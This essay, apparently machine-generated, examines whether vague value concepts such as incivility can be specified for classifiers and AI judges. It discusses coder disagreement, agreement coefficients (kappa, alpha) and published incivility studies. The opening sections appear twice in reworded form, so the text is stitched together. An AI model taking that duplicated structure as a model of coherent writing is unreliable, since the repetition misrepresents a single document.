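# Can incivility and other vague value concepts be specified well enough for machines to enforce?

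## What does it mean to specify a value concept for a machine?

Incivility is speech that people judge to break norms of respect. For decades, scholars of political communication have tried to identify uncivil messages, usually by giving trained readers, called coders, a written definition and asking them to label each message. The scholars disagree about which norms matter. Some focus on norms of politeness, so they count name-calling and vulgarity as uncivil. Others focus on the norms of democracy and consider it a serious offence to treat fellow citizens as if they had no right to take part. A separate term, intolerance, covers speech that attacks people's rights or standing, such as discrimination or threats, whatever its tone.

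Incivility is a value concept, meaning that applying it involves a judgment of good or bad. Other value concepts include "harmful", "fair", "biased" and "respectful". Online platforms and AI developers now need software to apply these concepts, for example to hide abusive comments or answer people respectfully. Someone therefore has to write down what counts as an instance or supply a large set of labelled examples, and most projects do both. The written part is the specification, such as the codebook that coders work from or the policy that a moderator applies to a post.

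### From a comment to an action

In an invented example, a local newspaper reports on a council's vote on school funding, and a reader comments, "The councillor either can't read a budget or hopes we can't."

One person would label this comment uncivil because it sneeringly calls an official stupid or dishonest and offers no figures. Another would label it civil because it criticizes how an elected official did the job, as voters need to be able to do, and contains no abuse. Both people have understood the comment, and neither is being careless. It is a borderline case, meaning that competent raters who know the facts can reasonably differ on it.

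Now suppose the newspaper wants software to handle its comments. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, set out the steps in such a project, adapting a scheme from political science. Developers start with everything people mean by "incivility", narrow it to an explicit definition, build instruments from the definition (guidelines for raters, classifiers, rules for combining votes), and apply the instruments to get labels. The editors might define a comment as uncivil if it attacks a person's character or intelligence rather than the person's conduct. Three coders read the councillor comment. Two take "can't read a budget" as a remark about intelligence, and the third takes it as a remark about the vote, which is conduct. By majority vote, "uncivil" becomes the gold label, the single label that everyone who later uses the data treats as correct.

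An engineer then trains a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to score new ones. A month later somebody posts a similar line about the mayor. The classifier scores it 0.62 for incivility, the site hides everything above 0.60, and the writer gets a notice about breaking the civility rule. By now the record no longer includes the third coder's vote. The 0.60 threshold did not come from the meaning of "uncivil" either. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that the choice of a classifier's threshold depends partly on utility, which here means how much the newspaper minds hiding a fair comment compared with leaving up a nasty one.

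Wallach and colleagues distinguish disputes over a concept's definition from disputes over the instrument used to measure it. The writer of the mayor comment could start either kind. They could object to the definition by saying "Criticising a politician's competence isn't uncivil", or accept the definition and object to how it was applied by saying "I was talking about conduct, which your rule allows". Better coders or a better classifier can address only the second objection.

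Some projects now replace the coders and the trained classifier with an AI judge, a language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to read and write it) that takes a specification and a text and returns a verdict or a score. Platforms can use AI judges to check users' posts, and developers use them to grade the answers of other models. Developers also write model specifications, which are documents describing how their own models should act. A constitution is a set of principles with the same purpose, and in the method called Constitutional AI the model criticises its own outputs against those principles. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, point out that such principles have to be general to cover many situations, and so they rely on words like "harmful", "aggressive" and "biased". A human coder who is unsure about the councillor comment can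 ask the editors what they meant, but an AI judge set up to answer yes or no will pick one even when the specification is unclear.

### What the labels are for

How much a disputed label matters depends on its use. A researcher may only want to know whether comments have become less civil since last year. Hopkins and King (2010), in *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, observe that computer scientists mostly build methods to classify individual documents, while social scientists want the proportion of documents in a category. A method can do well at one task and badly at the other. Suppose 180 of 1,000 comments are uncivil by some agreed standard. A rater who misses 60 of them and wrongly flags 60 others will report the correct figure, 18 percent, despite misjudging 120 comments. A second rater who makes only 50 mistakes, all of them misses, will report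 13 percent. Jerzak, King and Strezhnev (2022), in *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, warn that when a method classifies each document and then counts, bias in the proportions can grow even while accuracy on single documents improves.

So researchers can detect a trend despite a good deal of random error, because slips and lapses of attention average out over many raters. They can sometimes detect one even when coders disagree about standards. Strict coders may find twice as much incivility as lenient ones in both years and still agree that it rose. But if the mix of comments changes, for example if swearing falls while sarcasm about officials rises, the direction of the trend depends on whose standard the researcher used.

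A second use of labels is to train a model, which learns patterns from thousands of them. Random labeling errors partly cancel out, but the model will learn a standard that most raters share and apply it to cases no rater saw, even when the raters who disagreed had good reasons.

When a site removes posts or suspends accounts, its errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. Wrongly sparing one person's comment does nothing for someone whose comment was wrongly removed. Anyone whose comment is removed can also fairly ask for a reason, and the fact that two of three coders judged it uncivil is a weak one.

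### Vague, ambiguous and contested

People often use "vague" to describe three separate problems with words like "incivility", and these problems call for different treatment.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. "Tall" is the usual example. Everybody knows what it means, but no measurement will settle whether a man of 1.8 metres is tall. Incivility is vague in the same way, because sarcasm comes in degrees and there is no particular degree at which it becomes uncivil. Incivility is also vague along several dimensions at once. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes how vagueness can affect which features count and how much weight each gets, as well as where the threshold lies. A coder looking at the councillor comment has to weigh its tone, target, relevance and lack of evidence, with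 no fixed rule for how much each counts against the others.

A word is ambiguous when it has more than one legitimate meaning. "Bat" can mean the animal or the club. "Incivility" can mean rudeness or a breach of democratic norms, and the councillor comment is plausibly uncivil in the first sense and plainly acceptable in the second. Ambiguity differs from generality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of "aunt", which covers a mother's sister and a father's sister without having two meanings. Similarly, a codebook that forbids "insults" covers insults to politicians and insults to other commenters. Its author may want to treat the two differently, but the word is not ambiguous on that point.

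A codebook's author can remove ambiguity by declaring that "incivility" means rudeness, which is one of its ordinary English senses, but borderline cases will remain. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of "harmful", which can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm; a rule that specifies emotional harm still leaves raters to decide how much distress is enough. The author can stipulate a line, for instance that two insulting words make a comment uncivil and one does not, but such a line cannot be right or wrong about what the word means. According to the Stanford entry on vagueness, we judge sharpened definitions by their simplicity, their fruitfulness and how much existing usage they preserve. For a platform, another criterion would be whether the line treats people fairly.

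The third trouble comes from a kind of concept that the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) described in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, one whose proper use "inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses". Gallie argued that these disputes can be genuine, with respectable arguments on every side. His example is a championship in a game something like skittles, with no points and no official judges. Each team bowls in its own style, one for speed, another for direction or swerve, and its supporters sincerely call it the champion because they think it plays the game best. On Gallie's account, such a concept credits someone with a valued achievement that has several parts. People can rank the parts differently without absurdity, and changing circumstances can alter what counts. Each side also knows that others contest its usage and has some grasp of their criteria.

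Gallie wrote about art, democracy and the Christian tradition, but his account also seems to fit civility. Civility is a valued achievement made up of courtesy, honesty, willingness to listen and respect for opponents as equals, and people rank these parts differently. "Incivility" names a failure, so it meets his first condition, that the concept describe a valued achievement, only through its opposite.

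Gallie considered the objection that the parties might just be using one word for two concepts, and would stop arguing if somebody pointed this out. He answered that the dispute is real when all the parties trace their practice back to an exemplar whose authority they all accept. It is unclear from the two camps' writings whether politeness and democratic respect share such an exemplar. If they don't, scholars can use a different word for each concept, and the separate term "intolerance" partly does this. I expect the newspaper would still have to decide whether to forbid impoliteness or violations of democratic respect, and the losing side would still say that the site has got civility wrong.

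## What does it mean to specify a value concept for a machine?

Incivility is speech that people judge to break norms of respect. Scholars of political communication have tried for decades to identify uncivil messages, usually by giving trained readers, called coders, a written definition and asking them to label each message. The scholars disagree about which norms matter. Some focus on norms of politeness and count name-calling and vulgarity as uncivil. Others focus on norms of democracy and see the serious offence as treating fellow citizens as if they had no right to take part. A separate term, intolerance, covers speech that attacks people's rights or standing, such as discrimination or threats, whatever its tone.

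Incivility is a value concept, as are "harmful", "fair" and "biased". Applying one involves a judgment of good or bad. Online platforms and AI developers now want software to apply these concepts, for example by hiding abusive comments or answering people respectfully. Somebody therefore has to write down what counts as an instance, supply a large set of labelled examples, or both. The written part is the specification, such as the codebook that coders work from or the policy that a moderator applies to a post.

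### From a comment to an action

In an invented example, a local newspaper reports on a council's vote over school funding, and a reader comments, "The councillor either can't read a budget or hopes we can't."

One person would label this comment uncivil because it sneeringly calls an official stupid or dishonest and offers no figures. Another would label it civil because it criticizes how an elected official did the job, and voters need to be able to make such complaints. Both understand the comment, and neither is being careless. It is a borderline case, meaning that competent raters who know the facts can reasonably disagree about it.

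Now suppose the newspaper wants software to handle its comments. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapt a scheme from political science to describe the steps in such a project. The project starts from everything people mean by "incivility" and narrows this to an explicit definition. It then builds instruments from the definition (guidelines for raters, classifiers, rules for combining votes) and applies them to get labels. The editors might define a comment as uncivil if it attacks a person's character or intelligence rather than the person's conduct. Three coders read the councillor comment. Two take "can't read a budget" as a remark about intelligence, and the third takes it as a remark about the vote, which is conduct. By majority vote, "uncivil" becomes the gold label, which everyone downstream treats as correct.

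An engineer then trains a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to score new ones. A month later, somebody posts a similar line about the mayor, and the classifier scores it 0.62 for incivility. The site hides everything above 0.60, so the writer gets a notice about breaking the civility rule. Neither the score nor the notice shows that one coder dissented. The newspaper also had to choose the 0.60 threshold, because the meaning of "uncivil" does not supply one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that the choice of a classifier's threshold depends partly on utility, which here means how much the newspaper minds hiding a fair comment compared with leaving up a nasty one.

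Wallach and colleagues separate disputes over the definition from disputes over the instrument, and the writer of the mayor comment could raise either kind. The writer could object to the definition by saying, "Criticising a politician's competence isn't uncivil," or accept the definition but object to how it was applied by saying, "I was talking about conduct, which your rule allows." Better coders or a better classifier can address only the objection to how the definition was applied.

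Some projects now replace the coders and the trained classifier with an AI judge, a language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to read and write it) that takes a specification and a text and returns a verdict or a score. Platforms can use AI judges to assess users' posts, and developers use them to grade other models' answers. Developers also write model specifications, which describe how their own models should act, and constitutions, which are sets of principles with the same purpose. In the method called Constitutional AI, the model criticises its own outputs against those principles. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, point out that such principles have to be general to cover many situations, and so they rely on words like "harmful", "aggressive" and "biased". A human coder who gets stuck on the councillor comment can ask the editors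 what they meant, but an AI judge set up to answer yes or no will pick one even when the specification is unclear.

### What the labels are for

How much a disputed label matters depends on its use. A researcher may only want to measure a trend, such as whether comments have become less civil since last year. Hopkins and King (2010), in *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, observe that computer scientists mostly build methods to classify individual documents, while social scientists want the proportion of documents in a category. A method can do well at one task and badly at the other. Suppose 180 of 1,000 comments are uncivil by some agreed standard. A rater who misses 60 of them and wrongly flags 60 others misjudges 120 comments but reports the correct proportion, 18 percent. A more accurate rater who misses 50 and wrongly flags none reports 13 percent.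 Jerzak, King and Strezhnev (2022), in *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, warn that when a method classifies each document and then counts, bias in the proportions can grow even while accuracy on single documents improves.

So researchers can detect a trend despite a good deal of random error, such as slips of attention, because it averages out over many raters. They can sometimes detect one even when coders disagree about standards. Strict coders may find twice as much incivility as lenient ones in both years and still agree that it rose. But they will disagree about the direction of the trend if the mix of comments changes, say if swearing falls while sarcasm about officials rises, because the result then depends on whose standard the researcher used.

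The raters' standard matters more when a developer uses their labels to train a model. The model learns whatever regularities it finds in thousands of labels. Random errors partly cancel out, but a standard that most raters share remains, and the model will apply it to situations no rater ever saw.

When a site removes a post or suspends an account, its errors can't average out. A person whose comment is removed gains nothing when the site wrongly spares someone else's. That person can also fairly ask for a reason, and agreement between two of three coders is a weak one.

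### Vague, ambiguous and contested

A word like "incivility" is vague, ambiguous and contested, and careful drafting fixes only some of these problems.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* defines a term as vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. For example, neither knowing what "tall" means nor measuring a man at 1.8 metres settles whether he is tall. Incivility is vague in the same way, because sarcasm comes in degrees and no particular degree is the point at which it becomes uncivil. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, vagueness can also affect which features count and how to weigh them. A coder judging the councillor comment has to weigh its tone against its relevance and its lack of evidence, with no fixed rule for how much each one counts.

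A term is ambiguous when it has more than one legitimate meaning. "Bat" can mean the animal or the club. "Incivility" can mean rudeness or a breach of democratic norms, and the councillor comment is plausibly uncivil in the first sense but hard to fault in the second. A term can also be general without being ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of "aunt", which covers a mother's sister and a father's sister without having two meanings. Similarly, a codebook that forbids "insults" covers insults to politicians and to other commenters, and the word is not ambiguous on that point even though the codebook's author may want to treat the two differently.

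A codebook's author can resolve the ambiguity of "incivility" by declaring that it means rudeness, which is one of the word's ordinary meanings, but borderline cases remain. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of "harmful", which can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm. A rule that specifies emotional harm still leaves raters to decide how much distress is enough. The codebook's author can stipulate a line, for instance that two insulting words make a comment uncivil and one does not, but nobody can check that line against the facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people judge a sharpened definition by its simplicity, its fruitfulness and how much existing usage it preserves.

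A deeper problem is that some concepts are contested. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) described concepts whose proper use "inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses", and argued that these disputes can be genuine, with respectable arguments behind them. His example is a championship in a game like skittles, with no points and no official judges. Each team bowls in its own style, favoring speed, direction or swerve, and its supporters call it the champion because they think it plays the game best. Such a concept credits someone with a valued achievement. The achievement has several parts, people can rank the parts differently without absurdity, and changing circumstances can alter what counts as the achievement. Each side also knows that others contest its use of the concept, and partly understands their criteria.

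Gallie wrote about art, democracy and the Christian tradition, but civility seems to fit his account too. It is a valued achievement made up of courtesy, honesty, willingness to listen and respect for opponents as equals, and people rank these differently. "Incivility" names a failure, so it meets the achievement condition only through its opposite.

Gallie anticipated the objection that the parties may be using one word for two concepts, and would stop arguing if somebody pointed this out. He answered that the contest is real when all the parties trace their practice back to a common exemplar whose authority they accept. Politeness and democratic respect do not obviously share one. If they don't, scholars can use a different word for each concept, as the separate term "intolerance" partly allows. The newspaper would still have to decide which of the two to enforce, and the losing side would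 probably go on saying that the site had got civility wrong.

### Why raters disagree

When two coders label the councillor comment differently, one of them may have made an error. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) traces random disagreement to passing states such as inattention or fatigue. Alternatively, the codebook may leave "attack" undefined, or the comment may lack context that a coder needs. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur, which a coder cannot classify as hate speech or otherwise without knowing who wrote it. Or the coders may understand both the codebook and the comment but differ in their values, one holding that officials deserve courtesy and the other that they should put up with scorn. This kind of disagreement is patterned because it follows from the coders' standards, and hiring many more coders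 from the same population would reproduce the split.

Other researchers classify the causes differently. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, group them into features of the data, the task and the annotator. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, list error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and annotator identity, and argue that problems that look alike in the labels often need different fixes. Adding raters reduces the effect of error, and rewriting a rule helps with unclear wording. When raters differ in values, somebody has to decide whose standard applies or record more than one.

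Asking a coder the same question twice is an easy way to catch errors. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, uses "stability" for a coder's consistency with their own earlier answers, and distinguishes it from agreement between different coders. If two coders disagree and each repeats their original answer, carelessness is an unlikely explanation, and the disagreement is more likely to come from the wording or the coders' values.

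Unclear wording and conflicts between values are much harder to separate, because clarifying the wording often means choosing between the values. Suppose the newspaper's coders ask whether an accusation of dishonesty counts as an attack on character. The editor adds a line to the codebook saying that it does unless the writer gives evidence, and in the next round the coders agree. The editor has clarified the wording, but has also decided that protecting officials from unsupported accusations matters more than letting readers voice a suspicion they cannot prove. The coder who thought otherwise has followed the instruction without changing their mind. Wallach and colleagues hold that measuring an abstract concept always involves choosing which of its meanings to reflect. An explicit definition at least lets the people it affects see that choice and dispute it.

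### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two coders give the same label. It misleads, because coders who labelled at random would also agree on some items, and on a great many if nearly everything falls in one category. Researchers therefore use coefficients that correct for chance. The best known is kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

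Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The agreement expected by chance depends on how often each coder uses each label. Suppose two coders agree on 84 of 100 comments. If each calls half of the comments uncivil, they would both say "uncivil" by chance on 25 comments and both say "civil" on another 25, so expected agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.84 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.68. If each calls only 18 uncivil, expected agreement is 0.18² + 0.82², about 0.70, and kappa drops to 0.46.

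| | Each calls 50 uncivil | Each calls 18 uncivil |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose "uncivil" | 42 | 10 |
| Both choose "civil" | 42 | 74 |
| The coders split | 16 | 16 |
| Observed agreement | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Expected agreement | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Kappa | 0.68 | 0.46 |

The drop reflects a real difference in how often the coders agree about flagged comments. In the balanced case, when one coder flags a comment, the other agrees 42 times out of 50. In the lopsided case, the other agrees only 10 times out of 18, which is a weak justification for hiding someone's comment. Most of the 84 percent agreement in that case comes from comments that nobody would have thought to flag.

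Alpha, which Klaus Krippendorff devised, is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. For two coders and simple categories, this is kappa's formula rearranged, except that alpha estimates chance agreement from both coders' pooled labels (with a small correction for sample size), while kappa uses each coder's labels separately. Alpha equals kappa to two decimals in both columns of the table, but the two can differ when one coder uses a label more often than the other. If one coder calls 26 comments uncivil and the other calls only 10 of those 26 uncivil, they still agree on 84 comments and alpha stays at 0.46, but kappa rises to 0.48 even though the coders now disagree about how common incivility is. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) objects to kappa because systematic disagreement can inflate it in this way.

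Alpha also works with any number of coders, with missing labels, and with graded scales, where small disagreements should count less than large ones. In a worked example by Hayes and Krippendorff, five observers rate newspaper articles on a four-point scale. For the same ratings, alpha is 0.48 if the four points are treated as unrelated categories and 0.76 if they are treated as ordered.

The coefficient required depends on what the labels are for. Even a very high coefficient shows only that the coders apply the same standard, and Harvey and colleagues warn against taking agreement as evidence that the labels capture the intended concept. If the newspaper hired all its coders from the councillor's staff, they might well reach an alpha of 0.95 while applying a standard of civility that few of its readers would accept.

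## How reliably have researchers been able to code incivility?

Trained coders agree closely about swearing, less about insults, and even less about whether a remark on a policy is contemptuous or merely critical. For incivility as a whole, studies usually report an alpha or kappa between 0.7 and 0.9. But the studies define incivility differently, and some of the figures are too high because of how researchers trained the coders, merged categories or handled cases that coders could not settle.

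### Four definitions and two comments

Most studies that count uncivil messages define incivility by tone, as Rossini (2022) observes in *Beyond Incivility*. In a 2005 study of televised politics, Diana Mutz and Byron Reeves described it as "gratuitous asides that show a lack of respect and/or frustration with the opposition", which treats incivility as a breach of everyday politeness. The comment from the invented newspaper, "The councillor either can't read a budget or hopes we can't," probably qualifies, because the writer could have disputed the figures without the sneer. But a coder might hesitate over "gratuitous", since the writer may believe the councillor is misleading people and consider that the main point.

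Papacharissi (2004), in *Democracy online*, objected that definitions like this confuse civility with good manners. In this view, a driver who cuts someone off is rude but does no lasting harm to the common good, and democracy can benefit from heated argument. Papacharissi's coders therefore called a message uncivil only if its writer threatened democracy (for example, by proposing to overthrow an elected government), stereotyped anyone, or threatened other people's rights. The councillor comment does none of these, although the coders would have marked it as impolite on a separate list that included aspersions and sarcasm. The stereotype criterion covers even a mild label such as "liberal", so "Like every liberal, the councillor can't read a budget" would be uncivil because of its first three words.

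Kevin Coe, Kate Kenski and Stephen Rains (2014) returned to tone in *Online and Uncivil?*, defining incivility as features of a discussion that convey "an unnecessary disrespectful tone" toward the forum, its participants or its topics. They listed five forms, including name-calling and accusations of lying. "Can't read a budget" disparages a person, so it counts as name-calling. "Hopes we can't" hints at deceit, but a coder who reads the codebook literally might not mark it as an accusation of lying, because the wording covers ideas, plans and policies and the target here is a councillor. The comment is uncivil either way, unless the coder thinks scorn for officials is sometimes necessary.

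Rossini separates incivility, which concerns a comment's tone, from intolerance, which concerns its substance. Earlier studies often combined the two. Under this distinction, a politely worded comment can be intolerant. The test for incivility is whether removing the rude feature would make the comment civil without changing its substance. This works well on "The idiot councillor got the budget wrong", where deleting "idiot" leaves the complaint intact, but badly on the original comment, where the insult and the accusation are the same words. A coder would probably still mark the original comment as uncivil and tolerant, because Rossini's list of uncivil features includes personal attacks and accusations of lying.

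The definitions differ more on a second invented comment, which contains no rude words: "Residents who pay no property tax should have no vote on school funding."

| Definition | "The councillor either can't read a budget or hopes we can't." | "Residents who pay no property tax should have no vote on school funding." |
|---|---|---|
| Mutz and Reeves | Probably uncivil | Civil |
| Papacharissi | Civil, though impolite | Uncivil |
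| Coe, Kenski and Rains | Uncivil | Civil |
| Rossini | Uncivil and tolerant | Civil and intolerant |

A newspaper that adopted Papacharissi's definition would hide the second comment and keep the first, and one that adopted Coe, Kenski and Rains's would do the opposite.

Real messages divide in a similar way. Papacharissi's coders applied both standards to 268 messages from political newsgroups, which were early text-based internet discussion boards. They found 38 messages uncivil and 59 impolite, and 80 were at least one of the two, so only 17 were both. If two coders had produced those two sets of labels while trying to apply a single rule, their kappa would be about 0.22, which most researchers would consider unacceptably low.

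Rossini studied 12,330 comments on Brazilian political news, taken from Facebook and news sites. Coders judged 37.8 percent of the comments uncivil and 7.8 percent intolerant, and 48 percent of the intolerant comments were civil in tone. A moderator who policed tone alone would therefore have flagged more than a third of the comments and still missed about half of the intolerant ones. Rossini also found that the odds of a comment giving reasons for its opinion were about 1.6 times as high if the comment was uncivil, and argued from these findings that moderators should worry about substance.

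Other researchers have also separated impoliteness from intolerance, though not all of them share this relaxed view of rudeness. In *Incivility in online discussion*, Rega and colleagues (2023) concluded that people used impoliteness to express partisan hostility, so that the issues dropped out of the discussion. *A Closer Look at Multidimensional Online Political Incivility* applies the same division to 13,000 American political tweets, which crowd workers labelled for harsh style and for intolerant substance.

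### Five forms of incivility in newspaper comments

Coe, Kenski and Rains collected every comment that readers posted on a local newspaper's website over three weeks, more than 6,400 in all. They reported coder agreement separately for each form of incivility, which shows where coders have trouble. Later researchers borrowed heavily from their categories. Esau (2021) lists the study's definitions and alphas in *Incivility (Hate Speech/Incivility)*, a database entry on how researchers measure incivility.

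| Form | What the coder looks for | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Vulgarity | Profanity, or words out of place in professional settings | 0.91 |
| Pejorative for speech | A disparaging remark about how someone communicates | 0.74 |
| Lying | A statement or hint that a plan or idea is disingenuous | 0.73 |
| Name-calling | Mean-spirited or disparaging words about a person or group | 0.67 |
| Aspersion | Mean-spirited or disparaging words about an idea, plan, policy or behavior | 0.61 |

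An alpha of 0.61 means that coders disagreed about aspersions 39 percent as often as they would have by chance, compared with 9 percent for vulgarity. If each form appeared in 20 of every 100 comments, a second coder would agree on 18 or 19 of the 20 comments that the first marked as vulgar, but on only about 14 of the 20 marked as aspersions.

Coders agree less when they have to infer more. They can find most vulgarity by looking for particular words, such as "pissed" and "screw", which the definition lists as examples. Disparaging remarks about speech also tend to contain recognizable verbs, such as "whining" or "spewing". An accusation of lying is harder to spot because the writer may only imply it. For name-calling, coders must judge whether words are mean-spirited, which depends partly on what the writer intended. They may disagree, for example, about whether "bureaucrat" is a job description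 or an insult.

Aspersion is probably the hardest to code because all criticism of a policy disparages it to some degree. Nobody would call "this budget doesn't add up" uncivil, but many people would call "this budget is a sick joke" uncivil. Criticism turns into contempt somewhere between the two, perhaps around "this budget is amateurish", but the codebook doesn't specify where. If two coders draw the line in different places, their disagreements will be systematic.

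Natalee Seely's *Virtual Vitriol* (2017), a later study of political news forums, produced a broadly similar ordering. Esau lists its alphas as 1.00 for vulgarity, 0.84 for insulting language, 0.80 for accusations of lying and 0.79 for sarcasm. Shouting, which consists of capital letters and exclamation marks, reached only 0.83. These are easy to see, but Seely's coders had to decide whether a comment used them excessively.

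How much a coder must infer doesn't fully explain differences in reliability. In *Civility 2.0* (2015), Ian Rowe applied Papacharissi's three questions to online political discussion. Esau reports kappas of 0.86 for threats to individual rights, 0.80 for stereotypes and 0.66 for threats to democracy, none of which is a judgment of tone. Kappa may have been lower for threats to democracy because coders struggled to tell real calls for revolution from figures of speech, or because such calls were so rare that a few disagreements lowered it noticeably.

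Some definitions require coders to know things that aren't in the text. Sarah Sobieraj and Jeffrey Berry (2011) coded what they called outrage in talk radio, cable news, political blogs and newspaper columns. Their definition, which Lob and colleagues (2022) quote in *Unpacking the determinants of outrage and recognition in public discourse*, covers efforts to provoke anger, fear or moral indignation by means that include "misleading or patently inaccurate information". A coder has to know or look up the facts before deciding whether a remark about a tax bill belongs in the category, because the remark's tone doesn't show whether it is accurate.

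### Agreement in other studies

The table includes figures from two newer studies of related concepts alongside the earlier work. Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hate*, labelled memes for incivility and intolerance. Gerard, Mendelsohn and Lerman (2026), in *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse*, coded six kinds of hostile rhetoric toward social groups, such as blaming a group for social problems or denying its members' humanity.

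| Study | What coders judged | Material and coders | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papacharissi | Threats to democracy or rights, and stereotypes | 268 newsgroup messages; two coders | Perreault–Leigh index 0.91 |
| Coe, Kenski and Rains | Five forms of disrespectful tone | Over 6,400 newspaper comments | Alpha 0.61 to 0.91 |
| Rowe | Papacharissi's three categories | Online political discussion | Kappa 0.66 to 0.86 |
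| Seely | Eight forms of insult, stereotype and rude style | Political news forums | Alpha 0.78 to 1.00 by form; 0.81 overall |
| Rossini | Uncivil tone; intolerant substance | 636 of 12,330 comments; two coders | Alpha 0.83; 0.88 |
| Herrmann and colleagues | Uncivil tone; intolerant content | 2,030 memes; two experts and one trained non-expert | Kappa 0.77 and 0.78 between the experts; 0.37 to 0.42 with the non-expert |
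| Gerard and colleagues | Six kinds of hostile rhetoric toward groups | Sampled social media posts; two annotators | Mean kappa 0.64 |

The highest overall figure is Papacharissi's, but it comes from a more generous formula. With two categories, the Perreault–Leigh index is:

index = √(2 × observed agreement − 1)

The formula assumes that coders would agree by chance half the time, however rare the label is, and then takes a square root, which raises the result. An index of 0.91 corresponds to observed agreement of about 0.914. Coders found only 14 percent of the messages uncivil, so two coders using the label that often would agree on about 76 percent by chance. Kappa would be (0.914 − 0.757) / (1 − 0.757), or about 0.65. The same conversion turns the index for impoliteness, 0.89, into a kappa of about 0.70. Incivility has a higher published index than impoliteness but a lower kappa, because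 fewer messages were uncivil than impolite.

The table also mixes agreement on specific forms with agreement on an overall label, and one doesn't predict the other. Suppose two coders agree on which 20 of 100 comments contain an insult. They both call 6 of them name-calling and 6 aspersion, but they disagree on the other 8, with each coder choosing name-calling for 4. Kappa is then 0.56 for both name-calling and aspersion, but 1 for the overall label, "uncivil". The councillor comment could easily cause such a split, since "can't read a budget" might be about the councillor or about the councillor's work.

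For this reason, the overall alpha of 0.73 that Esau lists for Coe, Kenski and Rains is not very informative. It is the average of their five alphas, which doesn't show how often coders agreed that a comment was uncivil in some way. Seely's category of insulting language, which combines name-calling with remarks of the kind found in aspersions and pejorative speech, reached 0.84, well above Coe, Kenski and Rains's 0.67 and 0.61. Merging the categories may have raised agreement, though the two studies also used different comments and coders.

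Merging does no harm if the researcher only wants to know how much incivility there is. But a newspaper that allows harsh words about policies and forbids them about people needs the distinction that merging removes.

Rossini expected intolerance to leave less room for interpretation than incivility, but the evidence for this is thin. The combined alpha was higher for intolerance (0.88) than for incivility (0.83), but in comments from news sites the order reversed (0.85 and 0.88). The experts who labelled memes did almost equally well on both. The gap between the combined alphas also depends on only a few comments. If about 8 percent of Rossini's 636 double-coded comments were intolerant, as in the full sample, an alpha of 0.88 means that the coders disagreed on roughly 11 comments. Five more disagreements would have lowered the alpha for intolerance to 0.83.

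Incivility was also far from the least reliable category in that study. Coders reached only 0.72 on the topic of the news story, even though deciding whether an article is about formal politics or public policy, for example, seems factual. Low agreement can come from awkward boundaries between categories as well as from a clash of values.

### Experts and a junior annotator in the meme study

Herrmann and colleagues' study of memes shows how much the choice of coders can matter. They took 2,030 memes from the Hateful Memes dataset, whose creators had labeled each meme only as hateful or not, and had called the line between hateful and merely offensive content "murky". The researchers asked annotators to judge tone and content separately. Incivility meant a rude, disrespectful or dismissive tone, or an opinion expressed with unusual intensity. Intolerance meant content that threatens democracy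 and pluralism, such as prejudice, calls for segregation, or stereotypes used to disqualify a group. Annotators who found incivility had to name one of three subtypes, and those who found intolerance had to name one of nine. The researchers then reduced the answers to a yes-or-no label for each concept.

Two annotators were experts in the field and the third was a trained non-expert. All three learned the theory and the guidelines and then labelled the memes. They then met to align their interpretations and relabelled the memes on which the two experts had disagreed. A majority vote decided the final labels.

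The experts agreed about incivility on 88 percent of memes (kappa 0.77). The junior annotator agreed with one expert on 71 percent (kappa 0.39) and with the other on 69 percent (kappa 0.38). The kappas for intolerance were similar, at 0.78 between the experts and 0.37 and 0.42 between the junior annotator and the two experts.

In a majority vote on a yes-or-no label, the junior annotator could decide the outcome only when the two experts disagreed. The published shares imply that they disagreed about incivility on roughly 12 percent of memes. All three annotators agreed on about 64 percent, and the experts outvoted the junior annotator on the other 24 percent, or nearly 500 memes. The gold labels therefore mostly reflect the experts' shared standard, and calling them a majority vote of three makes them sound more representative than they are.

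The second round covered only the memes on which the experts had disagreed. If two experts agreed and only the junior annotator disagreed, the meme was not reviewed again.

It is hard to say who was right about those memes. The experts may have recognized coded references that the junior annotator missed for lack of training. Or they may have learned a theory of incivility that people outside the field don't share, so their agreement would be a poor guide to how ordinary users would see the memes. Asking the junior annotator to label a sample again, without discussion, would at least show whether the disagreement was consistent. Three people are too few to show how experts and non-experts differ in general, but kappas near 0.4 after a joint training session suggest that 0.77 should not be taken as the reliability of the concept.

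The table of agreement in Herrmann and colleagues does not show which round the experts' kappa comes from. If it was measured after the second round, the experts had already reconsidered every meme on which they had split, and their agreement before any discussion would have been lower.

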